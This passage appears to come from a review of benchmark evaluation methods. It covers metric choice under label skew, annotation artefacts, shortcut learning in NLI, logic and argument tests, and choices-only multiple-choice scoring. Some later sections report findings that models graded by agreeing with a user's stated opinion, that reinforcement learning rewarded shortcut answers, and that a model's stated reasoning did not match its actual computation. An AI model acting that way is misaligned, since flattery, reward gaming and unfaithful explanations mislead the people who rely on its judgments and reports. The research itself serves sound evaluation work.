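| Balanced accuracy | 75.2% | 3.3 points |
| Macro F1 | 70.7% | 4.9 points |
| Accuracy | 67.5% | 6.7 points |
| F1 | 61.7% | 9.4 points |

When violations made up less than 5% of the labelled examples, the loss from using accuracy was more than twice that on a balanced set. The simulation supports balanced accuracy over accuracy and F1, but it did not include MCC. It also drew each grader's true and false positive rates at random between 0 and 1, so about half the graders were worse than guessing. Real graders are probably better and closer in quality, so the choice of metric could matter more or less for them than in the simulation. The paper's main text and appendix give different sample sizes for the same results.

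The derivation assumes that the grader makes errors at the same rates on every model's answers. Fiedler (2026) tested this assumption in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, using answers to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. One grader, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but 0.09 on those from Gemma 3 12B. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the grader's raw labels put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting the labels with a single set of error rates for both models widened this false gap to 33 points. Another method, which used separately labelled examples for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at about 15 points. A high J on one model's answers therefore doesn't guarantee that a grader can compare that model with another.

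### The case for MCC, kappa and precision

Chicco and Jurman recommend MCC over accuracy and F1 because it uses all four cells of the confusion matrix and does not change when the positive and negative labels are swapped. Chicco and colleagues extend the argument to balanced accuracy. A high MCC guarantees high recall and high precision for both classes. High balanced accuracy guarantees only three of these four rates, and high accuracy or F1 guarantees only two.

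Their example is a test for a disease that affects about one person in 1,000. The test finds 100 of 101 sick people and correctly clears 94,900 of 99,900 healthy ones, so J is 0.94. But it also gives 5,000 false positives, so only 2% of its positive results are right, and MCC is 0.14. Both values are correct, but they measure different things. The test is far better than guessing, and a negative result is almost certainly right. But a clinic that treated everyone with a positive result would treat 50 healthy people for each sick one. If false positives are a serious problem, precision or F1 (here 0.04) is more useful than J.

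Chicco and colleagues concede that J is better for measuring how far a system is from guessing and for comparing systems tested on different data. In their example, a classifier that gets 70% of each class right has an MCC of 0.4 on a balanced test, and one that gets 80% of each class right has an MCC of 0.3 on a test with 5% positives. Someone who compared the two MCCs would choose the worse system. Vickers and colleagues make a similar point with a simulated model that answers half of a set of questions about images correctly and guesses the rest. Its accuracy was about 75% on questions with two possible answers but closer to 50% on questions with many, while J was about 0.5 on both.

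Kappa is even more sensitive to skew than MCC. A grader that labels 90% of each class correctly has a J of 0.80 at any prevalence. Its kappa is also 0.80 when the classes are equally common, but at a prevalence of 1% kappa falls to 0.14 and MCC to 0.26. *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (2026) compared GPT-4o with human judges of search results and found that kappa fell towards zero in groups of items where one label dominated. The study therefore used Gwet's AC1, an agreement measure with a different baseline. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports percentage agreement alongside kappa for the same reason.

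Kappa's severity is partly justified, because two judges who answer "no" to almost everything will agree often even if they never agree on a "yes". *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 language models as judges of chatbot answers, and on one benchmark raw agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 points. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an agreement of 0.849 and a kappa of 0.511. Under the standard formula, these figures imply a chance agreement of about 0.69, which is possible only if one label dominates. This seems inconsistent with the paper's description of the three labels as balanced, since balanced labels would give a chance agreement of 0.33 and a kappa of 0.77. Readers need the label counts to interpret kappa, just as they do for accuracy.

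Recent guides have not settled which metric to use for imbalanced data. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) calls F1 especially useful there but describes MCC as the more balanced summary. *TRIAGE*, a guide to reporting on clinical AI, says the field has no agreed standard and recommends MCC for imbalanced data.

### When reasoning raises accuracy and lowers recall

Another way to account for the harm of false alarms is to fix the false-alarm rate and measure recall at that rate. The system must score how likely each item is to be positive, so that the tester can raise the cut-off until, for example, only 1% of the negative items score above it.

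Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning's Razor*, used this method to test whether language models classify better when they write out their reasoning first. One task was to flag unsafe text, and the other was to flag hallucinations, here meaning answers that a supplied document did not support. The researchers used each model's probability for the positive label as its rating.

| Model and task | Accuracy with reasoning | Accuracy without | Recall at 1% FPR with reasoning | Recall at 1% FPR without |
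|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, trained for safety | 80.6% | 76.9% | 13.8% | 40.0% |
| Lynx-8B, hallucinations | 83.0% | 71.9% | 35.4% | 46.5% |
| Lynx-70B, hallucinations | 86.5% | 76.4% | 52.7% | 55.9% |
| QwQ-32B, hallucinations | 85.8% | 81.4% | 39.2% | 51.8% |

In every row, reasoning raises accuracy but lowers recall at a 1% false positive rate. At its usual cut-off, the safety model with reasoning wrongly flagged 15.3% of the safe texts, which would annoy many users of a real service. Raising the cut-off to bring that share down to 1% also eliminated most of its correct detections.

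The cause seems to be overconfidence. One harmless prompt asked for a script for a short video about making money with AI tools. The model rated it 9% likely to be unsafe before any reasoning, but 99% after writing about scams and vulnerable users. Ratings for false positives in general rose to near certainty during the reasoning, so a higher cut-off could no longer separate them from correct detections. Balanced accuracy at the usual cut-off would not reveal this, because it uses only the final labels.

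The pattern has exceptions. On CovidQA, a set of questions about Covid-19, QwQ-32B had a recall of 70.6% with reasoning and 26.6% without. It made few false positives on that set to begin with. The original Llama-3-8B, before the safety training, was less accurate with reasoning (77.7%) than without (80.0%). All the models are open and now old, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current systems. Averaging the ratings from the two modes largely removed the trade-off. For QwQ-32B on hallucinations, averaging gave 86.0% accuracy and 58.0% recall, both better than either mode alone.

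### When accuracy and F1 are informative

Skew does little harm to accuracy or F1 under several conditions, but these conditions do not rule out shortcuts. All the metrics above are calculated from the same confusion matrix, so none of them can detect a shortcut.

Accuracy is safe when the labels are balanced, because it then equals balanced accuracy. Collot and colleagues accept accuracy for graders that pick the better of two answers, where the labels are balanced by design. F1 can still mislead on a balanced test, because a model that always predicts the positive class scores 0.67.

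Accuracy is also meaningful on a skewed test if the test has the same mix of labels as the setting where people will use the system. If 90% of the claims that a fact-checking tool will check are true, its accuracy on a test with the same mix estimates how often it will be right. But Chicco and colleagues warn that the mix in a test set is often arbitrary. In medical data, for instance, it may depend on how many healthy volunteers the researchers recruited. Most reasoning tests have a similar problem, because there is no natural frequency of valid arguments to match.

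Reporting recall for each class gets around this, because a reader can then work out the accuracy for any mix:

accuracy = p × TPR + (1 − p) × TNR

The model with recalls of 1 and 0.2 would have an accuracy of 0.76 if 70% of the items were "yes" and 0.28 if 10% were. This assumes that the items within each class stay equally hard as the mix changes. Opitz recommends reporting balanced accuracy alongside accuracy, and also the recall of every class when there are few classes.

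When researchers compare systems on one test set, the baseline is the same for all of them, so no system scores higher merely because its test was easier to guess. If one of two systems has higher recall on both classes, and both systems beat chance, it also scores higher on accuracy, F1, balanced accuracy, kappa and MCC. These metrics can disagree only when each system has higher recall on a different class, as with graders A and B. A difference in accuracy or F1 may then reflect a tendency to predict one label, which the recall for each class will show.

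Reporting the baseline beside the score also makes the score much less misleading. An accuracy of 0.92 looks less impressive when a constant predictor scores 0.90. The model has closed only a fifth of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score, a fraction that matches its J of 0.20 in this example.

The metric should also reflect how serious each type of error is. Accuracy is appropriate if all errors are equally serious. F1 suits search-like tasks, where correct rejections have little value. On most reasoning tests, both classes matter equally, so balanced accuracy is the more natural choice. A designer who expects a miss to be four times as serious as a false alarm can count the errors of each type and multiply the misses by four.

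### Small classes and hidden subgroups

Balanced accuracy gives a rare class as much weight as a common one, however few items the rare class has. On a test with 990 items of one class and 10 of the other, a single answer in the rare class moves accuracy by 0.1 points and balanced accuracy by 5 points. The uncertainty of recall depends on the number of items in its own class and not on the size of the whole test. If a model gets 80% of a class right, the 95% confidence interval for its recall (by Wilson's method, a standard one for proportions) is:

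| Items in the class | 95% interval for a measured recall of 80% |
|---|---|
| 10 | 49% to 94% |
| 30 | 63% to 90% |
| 100 | 71% to 87% |
| 1,000 | 77% to 82% |

One of the examples that Chicco and colleagues use against balanced accuracy has too few negative items to estimate J precisely. It has 100,000 positive items and 10 negative ones, and the classifier gets 90% of each class right, so its J is 0.80. With nine of ten negative items correct, the interval for recall on that class runs from 60% to 98%, so the true J could be anywhere from about 0.50 to 0.88. The only real remedy is to collect more items of the rare class. In the simulations by Collot and colleagues, more labelled examples improved the choice of grader up to about 1,000 or 2,000, after which the gains were small.

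A rare class can also contain several kinds of item, and its recall then mostly reflects the most common kind. Bellinger, Corizzo and Japkowicz (2023), in *Performance Estimation bias in Class Imbalance with Minority Subconcepts*, built 16 two-class datasets in which the rare class consisted of subgroups, each half the size of the one before. They trained a standard classifier on each dataset and computed balanced accuracy on the full test set, then with only the largest subgroup in the rare class, and then with only the smallest. Across the datasets, the full score correlated at 0.970 with the score for the largest subgroup and at 0.555 with the score for the smallest. For F1, the correlations were 0.963 and 0.491.

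Some of the smallest subgroups had only a few items, so noise in their scores would lower the correlation even if the metric were fair. Giving every subgroup equal weight narrowed the gap, to 0.883 for the largest and 0.688 for the smallest. Common methods for helping a classifier learn a rare class, such as repeating its training examples, widened the gap for unweighted balanced accuracy.

Weighting the subgroups requires knowing what they are. This is easier on a reasoning test than in most fields because designers often generate the items from templates and can report recall for each template or inference pattern. In the benchmark on probability operators, this kind of breakdown showed that Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble with negated questions about invalid inferences.

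## How patterns in the items stand in for reasoning

Metrics that correct for skewed labels can't detect shortcuts. But skew and shortcuts inflate a score by the same arithmetic, because always predicting the most common label is the best strategy for a rule that uses no information from the item.

### What one feature is worth

Let z be a feature that a rule can read off an item, such as whether the item contains the word "not", and let y be the correct label. A rule that sees only z can't tell apart two items with the same value of z. Its best choice is the label that is most common among them, which is right for a share max P(y | z) of those items. Weighting each value of z by its frequency P(z) gives the highest expected accuracy that the rule can reach:

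best accuracy from z = Σ P(z) × max P(y | z)

The sum runs over the values of z and the maximum over the labels. If z is the same for every item, only one term remains, max P(y), which is the accuracy of always giving the most common label. Using a feature can't lower this baseline, since a rule can ignore the feature, but it doesn't always raise the baseline either. If "yes" is right for 90% of the items with "not" and 60% of the items without it, the word predicts the label, but "yes" is the best answer in both cases.

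At the other extreme, if z is the entire item, the formula gives an accuracy of 1. A high value therefore does not prove that z is a shortcut. Someone still has to judge whether the feature is a reason the label is correct.

Consider an invented test with 500 "yes" items and 500 "no" items. A cue appears in 80% of them. Half of the cues point to "yes" and half to "no", and a cue points to the correct label 90% of the time. A rule that follows the cue where there is one and tosses a coin elsewhere has an expected accuracy of

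0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82

| | Rule answers "yes" | Rule answers "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label is "yes" | 410 | 90 |
| Correct label is "no" | 90 | 410 |

Accuracy, balanced accuracy and F1 (for either label) are all 0.82, while J, kappa and MCC are all 0.64. The classes are balanced, so correcting for skew changes nothing. A model that solved 64% of the items and guessed the rest would produce the same confusion matrix on average.

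Many weak cues can also combine to reveal a test's labels. If three cues each predict the correct label 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote among them is correct 78% of the time. In the formula, z then stands for all three cues combined.

### Habits of the people who write the items

The best-known cues come from natural language inference (NLI), the task of judging whether a hypothesis follows from a premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). The results and models from 2018 are now dated, but the results established how such cues arise. To build SNLI, a large NLI dataset, researchers showed crowd workers a photo caption as the premise and asked them to write one hypothesis for each label. The labels are therefore almost evenly balanced, and the most common one covers only 34.3% of the test set.

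In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) ran a partial-input test, which scores a model on items with necessary information removed. They trained a simple classifier, which counts words and word pairs, on the hypotheses without the premises. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly. On the two test sets of MultiNLI, a successor with more varied texts, it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, while always choosing the most common label would score about 35%.

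They called the patterns behind these scores annotation artefacts and traced them to habits that save a writer time. One caption described a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The entailed hypothesis was that at least three people were on the dock, the neutral one was that she was selling the sticks to provide for her family, and the contradiction was that she was not taking money for them. Across the dataset, entailed hypotheses tend to replace specific words with general ones ("animal" for "dog"), neutral ones tend to add a purpose or an adjective, and contradictions tend to use negation. "Sleeping" is another sign of contradiction, since it conflicts with almost any activity in a photo. Length is also a clue to the label, since half of the hypotheses with a combined total of 12 or more words and punctuation marks are neutral.

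Workers may have picked up some of these habits from the SNLI instructions. The example there changed two dogs in a field to "animals outdoors" and added a purpose clause to make a neutral sentence, and both patterns recur throughout the data. Even the most predictive words are fairly rare, however, so the classifier got its score from many small cues.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, tried a similar test on ten datasets and beat the most common label on six. Five of the ten show how skew and cues combine:

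| Dataset | Source of the hypotheses | Most common label | Hypothesis alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Crowd workers wrote them | 34.3% | 69.0% |
| SPR | Templates filled from an older dataset | 65.4% | 86.6% |
| SciTail | Science questions turned into statements | 60.0% | 66.6% |
| ADD-1 | Premises with one adjective added or removed | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| DPR | Sentences with a pronoun replaced | 50.0% | 50.0% |

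The scores for SPR and ADD-1 are nearly equal but have different causes. On ADD-1 the classifier gave every item the same label, so skew explains its entire score. On SPR skew explains 65 points and patterns in the hypotheses add another 21, enough to beat the best published result that used the premises (80.6%). The largest gain was on SNLI, where people wrote the hypotheses, but Poliak and colleagues found no general rule linking how a dataset was built to the size of the problem. They also point out that some of what a hypothesis reveals may be ordinary knowledge of the world. An absurd hypothesis is unlikely to follow from any sensible premise, and a model can learn this without learning inference.

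A dataset can contain a cue that a given model does not use. To test whether models use such cues, Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set into easy items, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard items, which it got wrong. The best of three NLI models given both premise and hypothesis had an accuracy of 86.5% overall, 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. They concluded that such models rely heavily on artefacts. The gap fits this explanation, but the 72.7% is also evidence that the model uses the premise to some extent, since the hypothesis-only classifier scores zero on the hard items by construction. Hard items may also be difficult for other reasons, such as an ambiguous premise.

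Some evidence, however, suggests that BERT, a 2018 language model that researchers usually trained further for each task, didn't rely on the hypothesis alone. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) removed the premises from MultiNLI items and tested models that normally receive both sentences. BERT's accuracy fell to 35.5%, about the share of the most common label, while an older kind of network still scored 45.2%. But an item without a premise is unlike anything in BERT's training, so the missing text itself may have caused the drop. The test also can't rule out that BERT used cues in the hypothesis when the premise was there.

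Replacing crowd workers with language models does not remove the artefacts. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) had GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B rewrite part of SNLI, and classifiers that saw only the new hypotheses reached 86% to 96%. A follow-up, *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), trained a hypothesis-only BERT on the human-written sentences, and it scored 88% on GPT-4's hypotheses and 72% on new human ones. GPT-4 seems to have shared the crowd workers' writing habits and followed them more consistently, possibly because language models copy features of the examples in their prompts. This matters for current benchmarks, many of which contain model-written items.

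### An argument test that fell to chance

In the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task, each item gives a claim, a reason for it and two possible warrants, which are assumptions that connect the reason to a conclusion. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The correct warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google. The wrong warrant is that all other search engines do redirect to Google, which would support the opposite claim. The correct warrant is equally likely to be in either position, so a model that always picks the same position gets 50% accuracy.

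Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, trained BERT on the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task 20 times. Its best run scored 77%, three points below the average for people without training. The result surprised Niven and Kao because the items require knowledge about the world that BERT had not been given. They found that BERT was relying on particular words in the warrants, especially "not".

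They describe a cue by its coverage, the share of items in which it appears in only one of the two warrants, and its productivity, the share of those items in which that warrant is the correct one. For "not", coverage was 0.64 and productivity 0.61. The baseline formula gives the accuracy of a rule that picks the warrant with "not" and guesses when the word doesn't help:

0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36 × 0.5 = 0.57

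On the test items alone, the same rule would get only about 52%, so this one word can't explain a score of 77%. BERT must have combined it with weaker cues. When Niven and Kao trained it on the warrants without the claim or the reason, which makes the task impossible to solve properly, its best run still reached 71%. Adding the reason raised the best score by four points and adding the claim raised it by two, and Niven and Kao add these gains to the 71% to account for the full 77%. That sum is not very rigorous, because the best results of separate sets of runs need not add up, and the median score fell when the reason was added.

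Their other experiment is much stronger evidence. For every item, they added a copy with the claim negated, which made the wrong warrant the right one. Each pair of warrants now appears twice, with opposite correct answers. P(y | z) is therefore 0.5 for any feature z of the warrants, and the formula gives a rule based on z an accuracy of exactly 0.5. BERT, trained on the original items, averaged 50% on the new test and never exceeded 53%. Niven and Kao concluded that it had learned nothing about understanding arguments. The training set had only 1,210 items, so the result is weaker evidence about what BERT could have learned from better data.

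### Cues in the logic itself

Items generated by a program can still contain artefacts, as *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) shows with SimpleLogic. Each item lists facts ("Alice is happy"), rules ("happy and tall, kind", meaning that anyone who is happy and tall is kind) and a query ("Alice is kind"), and is labelled by whether the query follows from the facts and rules. The properties are drawn from 150 adjectives whose meanings don't affect the label, and all items use the same sentence templates, so a model can't exploit human writers' habits.

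Forward chaining, a simple procedure, solves every item in SimpleLogic. It starts from the facts, applies each rule whose conditions hold, adds the conclusions to the facts and repeats until nothing new follows. An item's depth is roughly the number of rounds needed to settle it, and SimpleLogic goes up to depth 6. Zhang and colleagues proved that a BERT with n layers can carry out this procedure for up to n − 2 steps. They also set the parameters of a standard 12-layer BERT by hand so that it solved all items up to depth 10. BERT therefore has enough capacity to solve SimpleLogic, even if a trained BERT fails to do so.

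Zhang and colleagues used two methods to generate training items, because picking uniformly from all possible items would be useless when more than 99.99% of them have the maximum of 30 properties and 120 rules. Rule-priority sampling first picks how many properties, facts and rules an item has, generates them at random, and then works out the label. Label-priority sampling first decides which properties are true and then draws facts and rules consistent with that. Both methods can produce every item in SimpleLogic, and the same procedure gives the correct label whichever method produced the item. They drew 80,000 items per depth with each method and trained BERT on them.

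| Trained on | Tested on | Depth 0 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-priority | Rule-priority | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rule-priority | Label-priority | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Label-priority | Label-priority | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Label-priority | Rule-priority | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |
| Both | Both | 99.9% | 99.8% | 98.8% | 95.6% |
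| Both | Modified label-priority | 98.1% | 92.5% | 65.8% | 55.2% |

On an in-distribution test, where the test items come from the same process as the training items, BERT looks nearly perfect. When the sampling method changes, its accuracy at depth 6 can drop to 57.3%, not far above chance. Even after BERT was trained on items from both sampling methods, its accuracy fell on a third kind of item, which differs from label-priority items only in having more alternative proofs.

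In logic, adding a rule can make new conclusions follow but can never cancel an old one, so a query is more likely to follow when an item has more rules. Among the rule-priority items, 49.9% of those with 38 rules have a positive label, compared with 92.7% of those with 80 rules. A program that just counts rules would therefore be right on more than 90% of the items with 80 rules. Having more facts also makes a positive label more likely, while having more conditions per rule makes it less likely, because a rule with three conditions is less likely to apply than a rule with one.

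To find out whether BERT used the number of rules, Zhang and colleagues built a balanced version of the rule-priority data in which positive and negative labels are equally common at each number of rules up to 80. The scores at depth 6 were:

| Trained on | Tested on rule-priority | Tested on balanced rule-priority | Tested on label-priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-priority | 95.5% | 88.3% | 57.3% |
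| Balanced rule-priority | 97.0% | 94.4% | 68.1% |

BERT trained on the original data loses 7.2 points on the balanced test, where the number of rules no longer helps. Zhang and colleagues say only reliance on this cue can explain the loss. But BERT trained on the balanced data also loses 2.6 points there, so those items are probably a little harder in other ways, and the cue may account for closer to five points. Training on balanced data also raised accuracy on label-priority items by about 11 points, which suggests the cue had kept BERT from learning a more general method.

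Removing every cue this way soon becomes impractical, because balancing a group of items means discarding most of those with the more common label. If the rarer label makes up a share m of the group, only 2m of the items remain, so the designer must generate 1/(2m) times as many to end up with the same number. Among rule-priority items with 15 facts, 90.8% are positive, so the factor is about 5.5. If the average number of conditions per rule is also fixed within a narrow range, the positive share rises to 97.5% and the factor to 20. With the number of rules fixed at 58 as well, 99.1% are positive and the factor is about 56. A classifier using only these three counts would be right on 99.1% of the items in that last group without doing any reasoning.

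BERT trained on rule-priority data was right on 99.3% of the label-priority items at depth 2, so Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that BERT had not learned to reason is too sweeping for shallow items. BERT may have learned a sound method for short proofs and relied on statistics for longer ones. The reverse experiment gives less support for this, because BERT trained on label-priority data was right on only 66.9% of the rule-priority items at depth 1.

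In *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, Vompa and Tammet (2026) returned to these problems with a less demanding remedy. They added a slightly altered copy of each training item, with the label flipped and the counts almost unchanged. This reduced the correlation between the number of rules and the label from 0.28 to 0.02 on rule-priority items, and from 0.42 to almost zero on label-priority ones. The added items had to have the opposite correlation to cancel the original one, so a network that could recognise them might still use the number of rules to predict the labels of the original items.

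Vompa and Tammet trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on rule-priority items and tested them on label-priority ones. The added items raised accuracy by about 7 points on problems of up to depth 6, but only when the networks also learned to write out the steps of the proof. They suspect that a network without its cues needs some other signal to learn from.

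### When a network outgrows its shortcut

Using an even simpler task, Chou and Hoang (2026) found in *When Data Imbalance Helps* that whether a network keeps a shortcut also depends on its size and on how often the shortcut fails in training. Each item is a list of five whole numbers from 0 to 19, labeled by whether their sum is odd or even. The shortcut is to answer by whether the largest number is odd or even. Chou and Hoang controlled r, the share of training items on which the shortcut gives the right answer, and then tested the networks on items where the shortcut is always wrong.

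With r at 0.7 or 0.9, one-layer transformers were right on 90% to 100% of the items that fit the shortcut, but on only 1% to 20% of the reversed ones. Guessing would get half of the items right, so scores far below 50% indicate a shortcut. On an ordinary test with r = 0.9, such a network would have had an accuracy of about 0.9.

Two-layer networks did the opposite of what one might expect. Chou and Hoang trained 30 copies of each with different random seeds and counted those that at some point got every reversed item right:

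| Share of training items that fit the shortcut | One layer, one attention head | Two layers, two attention heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 0% |
| 0.7 | 7% | 43% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 77% |

At r = 0.5 the shortcut carries no information, so the two-layer networks failed because they did not learn the true rule, not because they relied on the shortcut. At r = 0.9, where the shortcut fits 90% of the items, the networks learned it quickly and soon had almost nothing left to learn from those items. The other 10% then produced most of the training signal, and a network with enough capacity could use that signal to find the true rule. Chou and Hoang say this mechanism is consistent with their measurements but do not claim to have proven it.

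The result is a reason not to assume that a biased training set must produce a biased model, but it doesn't yet support a general rule about model size. On one of the four tasks, a one-layer network did better than any two-layer network. With a stronger penalty on large parameters, 21 of 30 two-layer networks got every reversed item right at some point, but 15 of those later went back to the shortcut. All the networks were tiny, and the tasks were artificial.

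### Opinions in a grading task

Language models that people use can carry over shortcuts from their general training. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) asked six open models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters to judge whether solutions to mathematics problems were correct. Half of the 2,600 test solutions were correct. Each item ended with a user saying that the solution was correct, that it was incorrect, or that they were unsure.

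In the matched version of the test, the user called 1,235 of the 1,300 incorrect solutions "incorrect", along with 65 of the correct ones. A rule that reads only the user's opinion, answering "incorrect" when the user does and "correct" otherwise, would be right on 2,470 of the 2,600 items, or 95%. Its balanced accuracy would also be 95% and its MCC 0.90. In the reversed version, which uses the same solutions but swaps the opinions between the classes, the same rule would be right 5% of the time.

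The researchers measured AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen correct solution above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5. On the reversed test, the average AUROC of the six models was:

| | With reversed opinions | With the opinion removed |
|---|---|---|
| After training on matched opinions | 0.062 | 0.659 |
| Without that training | 0.113 | 0.619 |

After training on user opinions that matched the correct grade, the models almost always followed the user. They had done so nearly as often before this training, which suggests that they had already learned to agree with users. The models graded poorly when the user gave no opinion, but on the matched test, agreeing with the user would have made them look like excellent graders.

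Other cues affected them less. When the same untrained models classified biographies as those of attorneys or paralegals, with gender as the misleading cue, AUROC was 0.762 on the reversed test and 0.785 with references to gender removed. After training on biographies in which 95% of the attorneys were men and 95% of the paralegals were women, it fell to 0.271 on the reversed test. A shortcut's presence in a test is therefore weak evidence of how far a particular model will follow it. All six models gave single-letter answers and are well behind the current best, so the extent to which they followed cues may not carry over to models that reason at length.

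### Models that write out their reasoning

Writing out the reasoning greatly improves accuracy on the problems BERT failed on. Vompa and Tammet gave SimpleLogic-style items to open models with about 30 billion parameters. When the models had to answer immediately, their accuracy on label-priority items was about 50% from depth 2 onwards. When Qwen 3 30B wrote out its steps, it stayed above 90% on both label-priority and rule-priority items, up to depth 6. The trained BERT was not this consistent across sampling methods, and counting rules would not easily explain such consistency. The prompt described forward chaining and told the models to use it, so the test shows that Qwen could carry out the procedure but doesn't show whether it would have chosen it unprompted.

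Reasoning models can still learn shortcuts, because developers often train them by reinforcement learning that rewards any answer passing an automatic check, even one reached by a shortcut. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) trained a model this way on ExploreToM, a set of questions about what people in a story know or believe, in which surface patterns reveal many answers. Another language model graded the logical consistency of its written reasoning at 4.5 out of 10 before training and 1.0 afterwards. The grade for not making up facts rose from 3.2 to 9.8, but only because the trained model wrote so little that it had no need to invent any. Grades from a model are only rough, but the drop in consistency is large.

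*How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) reports a related effect in transformers trained on arithmetic with written steps. Some problems contained numbers that made the final answer very likely to be 0 whatever the intermediate result. The transformers relied less on the intermediate step in those problems.

*When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) detects this kind of behaviour in a reasoning model by removing the suspected source. It counts an answer as shortcut reasoning if the model is right with a hint in the prompt but wrong without it. For a model trained with a faulty automatic check, it repairs the fault and scores the same answer again. The tester doesn't have to judge how convincing the reasoning looks, but does have to know what to remove. A model whose answers vary from run to run will also sometimes fail the second time by chance.

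Reading a model's stated reasoning is less reliable, because the text may not match the computation that produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from 2024, adds 36 and 59. The model combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size. When asked how it got the answer, it described carrying digits as taught in school and didn't mention the lookup. The answer was correct and the method may have been reasonable, but a tester who trusted the explanation would have misunderstood how the model got there.

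*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites the SimpleLogic result, says that similar concerns arise for newer and larger models, and argues for scoring proofs instead of final answers. A proof can be checked step by step however the model found it, so a model that guessed the label from the number of rules would get no credit without a valid derivation.

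## How answer options give away the answer

A multiple-choice test is a classification benchmark whose labels are letters. If the designer places the correct answer equally often at A, B, C and D, a model that always picks the same letter gets only a quarter of the items right. But if the wording of correct options differs from that of wrong ones in some regular way, a model can still pick them out without using the question.

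One school science item asks which object would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, which gives off heat. The options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the four options without the question. Its output described most of them as kitchen items, and it picked the car engine, which is correct because an engine burns fuel. They then replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also a correct answer and leaves the question about equally hard for someone who knows the chemistry. This time the model wrongly chose the glass bottle as the odd one out.

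### Scores without the question

A choices-only test is a partial-input test that shows a model the options but hides the question, much as a hypothesis-only test hides the premise. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct option from the options alone. Where a benchmark had no training set, they trained the model on half of the test items and scored it on the other half. To compare tests with different numbers of options, the last column below rescales accuracy as (k × accuracy − 1) / (k − 1), where k is the number of options. On this scale, guessing scores 0 and a perfect score is 1.

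| Benchmark | Options | Guessing | Trained on options alone | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4 | 25% | 39% | 0.19 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder version of MMLU) | 10 | 10% | 41% | 0.34 |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 10 | 10% | 34% | 0.27 |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10 | 10% | 51% | 0.46 |
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 2 | 50% | 83% | 0.66 |
| GoldenSwag (completing a text) | 4 | 25% | 93% | 0.91 |

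The last two benchmarks are corrected versions of older ones. In the original TruthfulQA, the correct answer was often the odd one out, so the revised version has only one wrong option per item. GoldenSwag is a cleaned subset of HellaSwag. Models do worse on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag when they simply receive the options in a prompt, but the trained classifier does better on GoldenSwag than the 87% it scored on HellaSwag.

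These scores measure how much the options reveal to a model trained to answer from them. Without that training, Qwen3-4B got 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. Stronger models can do much better untrained. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) gave models only the answer options from 11,990 four-option questions in a Ukrainian exam for judges. Claude Haiku 4.5, given each question's options in eight random orders, was right 38.3% of the time. Ovcharov then dropped the questions Haiku had answered correctly at least five times out of eight. On the remaining 8,128, Haiku scored 20.4%, below chance, but GPT-5.6 still scored 51.5%.

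A choices-only score above 25% can also come from a preference for one answer position. To correct for this, Ovcharov computed the accuracy each model would get from this preference alone, which is the chance agreement that Cohen's kappa subtracts.

| Model | Accuracy, options only | Expected from position habit | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5% | 25.0% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.3% | 25.3% | 24.0 |
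| GPT-5.4 | 34.9% | 24.4% | 10.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0% | 23.8% | 8.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.2% | 28.7% | 0.5 |

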